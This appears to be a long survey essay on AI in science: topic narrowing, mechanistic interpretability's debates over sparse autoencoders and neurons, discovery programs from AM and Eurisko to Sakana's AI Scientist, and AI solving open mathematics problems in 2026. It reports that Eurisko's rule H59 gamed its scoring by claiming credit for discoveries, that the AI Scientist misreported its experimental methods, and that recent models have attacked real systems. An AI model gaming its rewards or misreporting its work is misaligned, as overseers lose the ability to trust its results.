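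*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that AI is contracting the focus of scientific fields, but the data don't support a claim that strong. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers and could not establish that AI caused the difference. AI papers might be more alike simply because they share a family of methods. They were also such a small share of the total that their focus could have narrowed considerably without much effect on science as a whole.

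In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used the full texts of 2.5 million papers from across science, published from 2015 to 2025, to measure how much vocabulary pairs of papers in the same discipline shared. In physics and mathematics, the range of topics stayed practically flat after large language models became widely available in late 2022. It shrank in computer science as researchers gathered around deep learning, but that decline had begun years earlier and slowed slightly after 2021. In the health and life sciences, the range seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but most of the fall disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions, which journals had been standardizing.

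Individual scientists may have become more adventurous. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that they worked across a broader range of fields after language models spread, with the largest increase among senior authors. This is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because each scientist can enter more fields while the profession as a whole covers fewer topics, if they all enter the same ones.

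## Mechanistic interpretability, a young field within AI safety

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internal parts of neural networks to learn how the networks work. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. Training sets the weights automatically, so the engineers who build a network don't know what any particular neuron does. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early definition that likens the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

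Mechanistic interpretability formed as a field between about 2020 and 2024 around one explanation of why neural networks are hard to interpret and one tool for interpreting them. By late 2026, its researchers disagreed about both.

### "Zoom In"

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an essay that set out a programme for the field. They compared their work to early microscopy, which revealed cells that nobody had known to look for and so changed what biologists studied. They hoped that looking closely at neurons and weights would change the study of neural networks in the same way.

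They worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. One of its neurons responds to cars. By reading the weights, they found that window detectors excite this neuron when the windows are near the top, and wheel detectors excite it when the wheels are near the bottom. They called a connected group of neurons like this a circuit.

The essay also discussed Kuhn and described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic because researchers had no common way to judge the work. Researchers from machine learning wanted a score to improve, while those who studied how people use computers wanted tests with users. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as natural scientists study an organism, by making claims that an experiment could disprove. The phage group had also imported its standards from an older science, but Olah and colleagues had read a theory of how fields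 form before they tried to start one.

### Superposition

Some neurons in InceptionV1 were hard to interpret individually because they were polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, a list of what each one responds to explains very little, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

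The main explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but a thousand form 499,500.

The drawback is interference. Suppose each of the six pairs among four neurons stands for a concept, and all four neurons fire. The concepts present could be pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3, and the activations don't show which. The scheme therefore works only if few of the concepts appear at the same time. This is a reasonable assumption for language, since a sentence about cats rarely mentions bread and tax law too.

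*Zoom In* offered one circuit as evidence. In that circuit, the car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs in the next layer. In 2022 Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they did store extra features this way when the features were rare enough. It was harder to tell whether large networks did so to the same extent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

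If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the concepts from the combinations. They do this by training a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

1. They run a language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point. This is often the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Every token (a word or part of a word) gives one list of numbers, **x**, which they rescale to a standard average size.
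2. An encoder turns **x** into strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on for a chosen number of features, usually many more than there are numbers in **x**. It sets negative strengths to zero.
3. A decoder has a fixed direction **d**ᵢ for each feature, here of length 1. It tries to rebuild the original list by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths: **x̂** = **b** + Σ *fᵢ* **d**ᵢ, where **b** is a constant.
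4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*.

5. People, or another AI model, read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name.

The first term in the sum penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalizes using many features. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, the second term ensures that only a very small fraction of the features are active for a typical input. In the example with four neurons, an ideal SAE would take four activations and return six strengths, nearly all of them zero.

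The researcher's choice of *λ* affects which features the SAE finds. If only one feature is present, with true strength *a*, the SAE minimizes (*a* − *f*)² + *λf*, which gives *f* = *a* − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.8, and a feature weaker than 0.2 disappears. Later designs reduced this distortion. But the training score still rewards accurate rebuilding from few features, so an SAE could score well with features that no person understands or that the network doesn't use.

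### Why the field adopted it

Researchers could train an SAE on almost any network without labelling any data, and get thousands of features to study. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found features including one that seemed to represent God. In an accompanying summary, Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". In 2024 it trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. A reviewer of the 2023 paper wrote that SAEs had significantly shaped the field's research, including the reviewer's own.

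Like the phage course, and unlike the Macy conferences, SAEs gave newcomers a method they could easily use to do the next piece of work. A student could train one on a small public model and find a feature nobody had described. This helps explain why the community converged so quickly, but it is not evidence that the features were the right units.

By then interpretability had much of what Mullins looked for in a specialty. It had its own style of publication, with interactive diagrams and informal notes. In *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), for instance, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Programmes such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program paired newcomers with experienced researchers, and the International Conference on Machine Learning held a workshop on the subject in 2024. Researchers also shared tools. In November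 2026, Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* that its public site had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

### Doubts about the instrument

Some researchers had noticed early on that SAEs lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when an SAE's rebuilt activations replace the real ones at a single layer, the language model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report this drop in performance on a scale that made it look small.

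In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE features did worse than a linear probe on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations from labelled examples, did better, including on kinds of request it had not seen in training. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues on the team announced a broader move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress.

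Another doubt was whether the explanations were real. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparent activity related to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence without a random network for comparison, though this doesn't mean that every SAE feature is an artefact.

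### The return to neurons

Meanwhile, other researchers had returned to neurons, the units that the field had abandoned. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers could describe a language model's computations with as few active neurons as SAE features.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that he and Olah misread the circuit they had used to introduce superposition. He says nothing later in the network uses the supposed combination of dog neurons, so that combination wasn't storing the car feature. He adds that it was the only such circuit they published or that he ever saw. He blames the messy neurons in InceptionV1's last layers on faults in its design and on weak tools. When he retrained the network with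 newer design features but the same size and data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer.

He thinks most of the remaining polysemantic neurons developed in stages from a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron might think its uses were unrelated. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that 2–4% remain unexplained.

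A news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), collected the objections. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata himself says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes.

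The next month, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish text that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

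*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies to them by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if error is allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, explaining one prediction may require following hundreds of thousands of them.

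Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached conclusions closer to Goodfire's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" both times. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

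Neurons have not clearly solved the practical problem either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had also done worse than this kind of classifier at Google DeepMind. Neurons did steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

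### The case for sparse autoencoders

Defenders of SAEs can accept much of this evidence, because an SAE that loses some information can still reveal something new. When Bushnaq raised the problem of lost information, Nanda agreed but guessed that SAEs could still be useful, and said that researchers did not know how to evaluate them. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, proposed judging them both by how accurately they rebuild activations and by how well people can explain their features.

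A classifier also needs labelled examples of what it is looking for, and SAEs don't. SAEs might therefore be more useful for finding unsuspected behaviour than for detecting known harms, which is all the DeepMind test measured. Neurons need no labels either, so this is not a reason to prefer SAEs to neurons.

The better argument against a complete return to neurons is that they make up only part of a language model. As Goodfire uses the word, there are no neurons in the residual stream or in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of the model, with none winning outright. Goodfire had nevertheless withdrawn its public SAE demonstration in February 2026, according to AI Engineer.

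Superposition still has supporters. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) assumes that each neuron contributes to several features. It adds that even a perfect list of features would leave misleading connections between them, because they all must pass through the same small residual stream. Anthropic published the paper three months before Shone and Dunlap's work, so researchers at the same company were publishing from different assumptions at about the same time.

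### What experts agreed on

Researchers converged on SAEs less independently than the number of papers suggests, because many relied on the same few demonstrations of superposition. By Cammarata's account, a central one was wrong. They also had good reasons at the time. In 2023, Anthropic's rater could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron in its small model, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. His new figure of 90% comes from a different model, better tools and a different definition, so the gap does not measure how badly the experts had judged.

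An AI system that had learned research taste in 2024 by imitating leading interpretability researchers would probably have recommended training more SAEs. In late 2026, the same researchers would have given it contradictory advice. Any benchmark that scores a model by its agreement with safety researchers has this weakness, since researchers can agree because they share an assumption. But it is too early to call SAEs a mistake. Most coding theorists worked on algebraic codes for about twenty years before other codes came closer to Shannon's limit, and interpretability has no known limit to compare its methods with.

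Researchers in the field worked on more than one approach. Tigges and colleagues cite studies of neurons from nearly every year between 2021 and 2026. When confidence in SAEs fell, other researchers already had results and methods to build on. This is the division of labour that Kitcher's model recommends, although nobody seems to have planned it.

Commercial interests make expert opinion harder to weigh. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Comparisons with a linear probe or a random network, both of which researchers could have run in 2023, are useful because they don't depend on which experts one trusts.

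Anthropic's team has also moved towards problems with quicker feedback. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to focus mainly on breaking models down completely into understandable parts. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. Lindsey argues mostly that this work is needed, because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and some have attacked real computer systems. But one of the field's original hopes was to anticipate problems in models not yet built, and a method's success at explaining a recent incident may be little evidence that it can do that.

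## Programs that picked their own questions, from AM to the AI Scientist

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that choose questions as well as answer them. Every such program needs a goal, a vocabulary for stating questions and some test of which results are interesting. If people supply all of these, the program may search well without much research taste of its own. Early builders wrote the rules for what counts as interesting by hand, while recent ones mostly leave that judgment to a language model.

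### AM's rules for interest

Douglas Lenat wrote AM as a doctoral student at Stanford. The program started with 115 simple concepts about sets, such as union and equality, and had no built-in knowledge of numbers or proofs (Lenat, 1976). Each concept was a form with about 25 slots, most of them empty, for things such as its definition, examples and generalizations. AM used about 250 hand-written rules of thumb, called heuristics, to choose which slot to fill next, how to fill it and when to create a new concept.

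AM kept suggested tasks on a list called the agenda. It calculated each task's priority from the reasons given for doing it, and always carried out the task with the highest priority. Its only goal was to keep its activities as interesting as possible, as measured by its own rules, and it was not working toward any particular theorem.

One of AM's heuristics was that if a test fails ten times as often as it succeeds, a looser version might be more interesting. AM found very few examples of equal sets, so it loosened "equal to" into "the same size as", which led it to the natural numbers. Another heuristic was to look at whatever gives an operation its most extreme results. When the operation is listing a number's divisors, the numbers with the fewest are the primes. AM also reached multiplication in four different ways. It conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes,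 and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Goldbach had conjectured in the eighteenth century.

The heuristic about extremes also led AM to numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, which has six, while no smaller number has more than four. Lenat disliked AM spending time on these numbers because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. But AM's rules kept generating reasons to continue, and a regular pattern turned up in the numbers' prime factors. Lenat then developed a small theory of them by hand, and later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. Lenat's taste would have stopped AM from pursuing one of its two best ideas, though AM could not have developed the idea without him.

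AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them reasonable to explore, and about two dozen of those significant. The remaining 60 or 70 were hopeless, such as the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2. AM could also get stuck in a loop, for instance by repeatedly combining the operation "compose" with itself. Lenat counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

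He also saw a problem with counting rediscoveries as successes, because he might have unconsciously written rules that led to concepts he already knew. The same problem affects today's language models, whose training data may contain the answer to a question that a researcher believes is new.

### Why AM ran dry

AM's results got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It missed even the obvious properties of exponentiation and never mastered remainders, so its number theory went no further. Lenat blamed the heuristics. He thought mathematicians develop new rules of thumb as they enter new subjects, whereas AM had to keep using the ones he had given it. He described heuristics as "compiled hindsight", which makes them least useful in subjects nobody has explored.

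Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who rebuilt parts of AM, found a more specific fault in its step from sets to numbers (Haase 1987, *Discovery Systems*). AM replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so any two lists of the same size became identical. A list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers", which gave them a meaning that the program did not have. AM used the rule that produced them, its most important one, only once. The rule worked by recognizing a few simple changes to a list's structure, and a row of identical Ts had no structure left for it to work on.

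Haase concluded that a discovery program must be able to build on its own results. Otherwise it soon runs out of material. With 115 starting concepts, for example, each way of combining two concepts gives only 13,225 (115²) ordered pairs to try.

Other critics complained that they could not tell why AM worked at all. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as an example of a wider problem in AI research, in which impressive programs had unclear theoretical content and so gave later researchers no stable base to build on. They called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat's thesis supports part of this complaint. He had combined many of the heuristics in large pieces of code, so he could not easily trace what each one contributed.

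In the same issue of the journal, Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, asked where the meaning of such a program's concepts lies and stressed how much depends on the way the program represents them. Lenat had already answered bluntly the year before, in *EURISKO*, that AM had really been exploring short programs in Lisp, the programming language he used, rather than mathematics.

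AM defined each concept with a few lines of Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it. It edited this code and treated the result as the definition of a new concept. For instance, changing "set" to "list" in the test for a set of sets gives a test for a list of lists. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, small edits often produced a meaningful mathematical idea. Lenat wrote that this made it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked". As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same kinds of edit produced far fewer useful concepts.

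Much of AM's success therefore came from its vocabulary, though readers might have credited its ratings of what was interesting. In experiments reported in the thesis, AM did noticeably worse but kept going when Lenat gave every starting concept the same worth. When he removed the concept of equality, it never reached numbers. These were only a few trials, but they suggest that AM depended more on having the right concepts than on rating them well.

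### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

In his next program, Eurisko, Lenat treated heuristics as concepts, so that the program could change them too. At first the results were terrible, because many heuristics contained more than a page of Lisp and almost any edit ruined them. Over six years, Lenat split the heuristics into small, labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce useful heuristics.

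Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into design rules. Nearly all the other players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 ships, each with one huge weapon. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organizers changed the rules to prevent such designs, and a very different Eurisko fleet won the next year.

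Lenat had supplied a reasonable starting fleet. He also went through the results every morning, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%.

Eurisko mostly found loopholes in the game's rules. Damage to a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first such hit still left enough people to run the ship. These tricks worked in the game, but Lenat thought few of them would apply to real ships.

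Eurisko also produced a rule that exploited its scoring system. Each heuristic had a worth, intended to identify good judgment, which went up when the heuristic helped to make a valuable discovery. The worth of a new rule called H59 quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. H59 contributed nothing, but whenever a new conjecture received a high rating, it added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards Lenat might add, so he had to put a small part of the program beyond their reach.

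In mathematics, Eurisko considered another thousand concepts in about 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Lenat agreed with those ratings, but the program found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He came to think that automated discovery works best in subjects that people have barely explored and in which the program can test its ideas by itself. Good ideas must also be common enough to find. When Eurisko designed computer chips, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and Lenat thought one in a billion would have been hopeless. He also pointed out that a program that tests its ideas on a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could not discover Einstein's.

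### Formulas for interest

Later researchers looked for general formulas to replace long lists of heuristics. Krenn and Champion describe two measures of surprise. Surprisal, which comes from Shannon's theory, measures how improbable an observation was. If its probability was *p*, the surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes an observer's beliefs. If *p*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis *h* beforehand and *p*(*h*|*D*) is its probability after seeing the data *D*, the Bayesian surprise is

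Σ *p*(*h*|*D*) log₂ [*p*(*h*|*D*) / *p*(*h*)],

added up over all the hypotheses.

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row. For an observer who knows the coin is fair, the surprisal is three bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because there is nothing to learn. For an observer who thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the surprisal is only 0.83 bits, but the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 8/9, a Bayesian surprise of about 0.5 bits. A program that looked for high surprisal could keep observing random noise forever. Looking for Bayesian surprise avoids this problem, because once the program has learned that the noise is random, more noise produces no Bayesian surprise.

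Such formulas have worked in limited settings. AI researchers rewarded agents for actions whose consequences the agents predicted badly, and the agents learned to play many computer games without using the score. In 2013, IBM's Chef Watson combined Bayesian surprise, measured against existing recipes, with an estimate of how pleasant a dish would taste. Chefs judged many of its recipes to be both new and pleasant.

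In science, someone still has to choose the hypotheses that a formula for surprise uses, and none of those in Bell's survey fitted a pulsar. Psychologists also usually say that people find something interesting when it is new and complex and they feel they could understand it. Krenn and Champion consider it an open question how a program could estimate whether someone would understand an idea.

### Adam and its model of yeast

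The computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues built Adam, a robot that chose its own experiments and carried them out. They gave it a model of the chemical reactions in yeast. Biochemists knew yeast carried out some of these reactions but had not identified the genes for the enzymes responsible. Adam looked for similar enzymes in other organisms and proposed yeast genes that might do the same job. To test a proposal, it grew yeast lacking the gene, added chemicals related to the missing reaction and measured whether they affected growth.

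In 2009 King's team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and that its experiments had supported 12 of them. The team also checked conclusions by hand. Adam went further than AM, since its results came from living cells and were new to biologists. But all its questions were about whether a particular gene produced a particular enzyme. People had chosen that form of question, the model and the statistical test, so Adam showed much more skill at experimental design than at problem choice.

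*Automating the practice of science*, a review by Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, including King, finds the same limit elsewhere. It reports that researchers have mostly automated tasks with clear objectives. Programs that design experiments usually search a range of possibilities that people have defined in advance, and they can do badly if the assumptions behind the search are wrong. In some simulation studies, choosing experiments at random worked better than using a theory to choose them.

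Musslick and colleagues think choosing research questions is harder to automate partly because scientists rely on their peers' opinions, news and funding announcements, which may be unreliable or hard for a machine to read. Some scientific goals also depend on personal preference, so nobody can turn them into a precise objective.

### Experiments that physicists had to decipher

The physicist Mario Krenn writes programs that design physics experiments. His team specifies a goal, such as producing a certain kind of entanglement (a quantum link between particles), and the program searches for an arrangement of equipment that achieves it. No physicist had managed to find some of these designs, and laboratories have built many of them. Other software can check that a design works, so the program does not need to judge whether the design is interesting.

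People then have to figure out why the design works. In 2017 Krenn's team learned a new way to entangle photons, the particles of light, by studying a design a computer had produced. Understanding a design usually took weeks, so the team looked for a definition of understanding that they could build into a program. They found one in the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt, who argues that scientists understand a theory when they can see its consequences without doing exact calculations.

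The team's next program, Theseus, introduced in 2021, represents experiments as simplified graphs and removes every unnecessary part. According to Krenn and Champion, physicists can usually understand its solutions at once. One solution entangled qubits, which have two possible states, and the team immediately saw how to extend it to particles with more states.

This has not always worked. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that come from events such as collisions of neutron stars. Calculations showed that more than a dozen of the program's designs should be more sensitive than the ones people had developed over decades. After half a year of study, the team still could not explain the main idea behind them, so physicists could not yet apply it elsewhere, the way they had applied the idea behind the 2017 design.

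### AI scientists built on language models

In 2024 the company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, which used language models to propose machine learning ideas, run the experiments, and write and review papers, for about $15 each. People gave it a research area and some working code to start from. The language model then rated each of its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, a job that Lenat's hand-written rules had done in AM.

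In their online lesson *The AI Scientist*, Bergstrom and West call Sakana's claims "merely hype". They say the system misreported the methods of its experiments, and that readers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such mistakes. Outside researchers who tried the system found that 5 of the 12 experiments it proposed failed because of coding errors, and that it described well-known ideas as new. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers by an improved version of the system to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

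Bergstrom and West also argue that language models do not reason, but the mathematical results of 2026 contradict this. Their other main objection is that papers are only a way of sharing knowledge, and that the value of science lies in what people come to understand. Better models would not remove this objection, as Krenn's unexplained detectors show.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, starts from a research goal supplied by a scientist. Several AI agents propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament of debates. In one test, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. The top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces use tails from various phages, which matched a result the team had not yet published. Critics noted that an earlier paper by the same team already contained an important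 part of the answer. Lenat's worry about rediscovery applies here too, and the microbiologists had supplied the question.

The research organization FutureHouse used its system Robin to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping retinal cells clear away debris, and picked out ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. People did the laboratory work, testing the drug on cells, not on patients.

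Robin's successor, Kosmos, takes an objective and a data set from its user and works for up to 12 hours. In tests its developers reported in 2025, scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements based on data analysis but only 58% for those that interpreted the findings. Kosmos was least reliable at interpretation, the part of the work that depends most on research taste.

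*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that people still specified the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success for systems such as Robin and Kosmos. Its main example is the search for better solid materials for batteries. An AI system can propose materials that conduct ions well, but someone must first decide whether the main obstacle is conductivity or something else, such as materials being unstable or too hard to manufacture.

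The paper also reports an experiment in which 12 leading models from four providers tended to suggest similar hypotheses. It attributes this partly to training that rewards models for answers people prefer. Kitcher's model shows why such agreement can hold a group back. Adding agents to criticize and rank ideas may not help much, because they can only choose among the ideas the underlying model produces.

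### Did other researchers take up the questions?

None of these systems clearly posed a new question that other researchers then took up. AM arrived at numbers with many divisors, but Lenat did the follow-up work himself, and Ramanujan had studied such numbers some sixty years earlier. Eurisko's fleets led the tournament's organizers to rewrite their rules, but Lenat had chosen the game. Adam, the co-scientist and Robin worked on problems that people already wanted to solve.

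Krenn's programs come closest. The design behind the 2017 discovery gave physicists a new method to study and use. But the program had only answered a question about how to produce a particular effect. Krenn's team turned the design into a general method by asking why it worked and where else the idea might apply.

It is too early to say the same of the newest systems with much confidence. Reber worked almost alone on Jansky's discovery for a decade, so a good question from 2025 could easily still be unnoticed. There is also no complete record of what AI systems have proposed. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends a central register where researchers would record every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. The register would include failures, and historians could use it to see which proposals other scientists later pursued.

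## AI and the open problems of mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check proofs, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems without a person judging each attempt. These results are the strongest evidence so far that AI can solve research problems, but much weaker evidence that it can choose them, because people had posed nearly all of these problems, often decades earlier.

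### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. He offered cash for solutions to many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult, so his prizes are a rough record of his taste. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website in 2023. Erdős had stated some of them unclearly, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. He hoped mathematicians would clear up the obscure ones and be left with "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

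AI developers also used the list as a benchmark. It suited them because it had grown to more than a thousand problems of widely varying difficulty, mostly in areas where language models were already strong. Hobbyists had much of the early success. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, started giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. On 4 January they solved Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

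Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Some problems had apparently stayed on the list because they had received little attention, not because they were hard.

### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

One of Erdős's problems was both hard and well known. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, nine points in a three-by-three grid have 12 such pairs. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and eventually stays below *n*^(1+*ε*) for every *ε* above zero. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) pairs, for some fixed *δ* above zero.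 The model used algebraic number theory, a distant subject that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, lists several more results from July, including one in which Anthropic's model Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by its model Astra, and on 6 October it released hundreds more.

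The most striking result in the October release was about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line with real part ½. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin sliver near the edge of the region around that line. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above ⅞, so the usual estimate for the number of primes below *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce this to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, the two limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

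On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalization. He released it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, all of which passed his independent checks.

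### The October release in numbers

OpenAI's August announcement left out the failures. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, complained that it gave "a numerator without a denominator". TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results. In October OpenAI did say how many problems it had set the model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The breakdown below uses percentages from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The last two rows overlap with the others.

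| October release | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of results | 372 | 9% of the problems tried |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 63% of the groups |
| Solutions of special cases | about 100 | 27% of the groups |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the groups |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of the groups |

The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems. In the first four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

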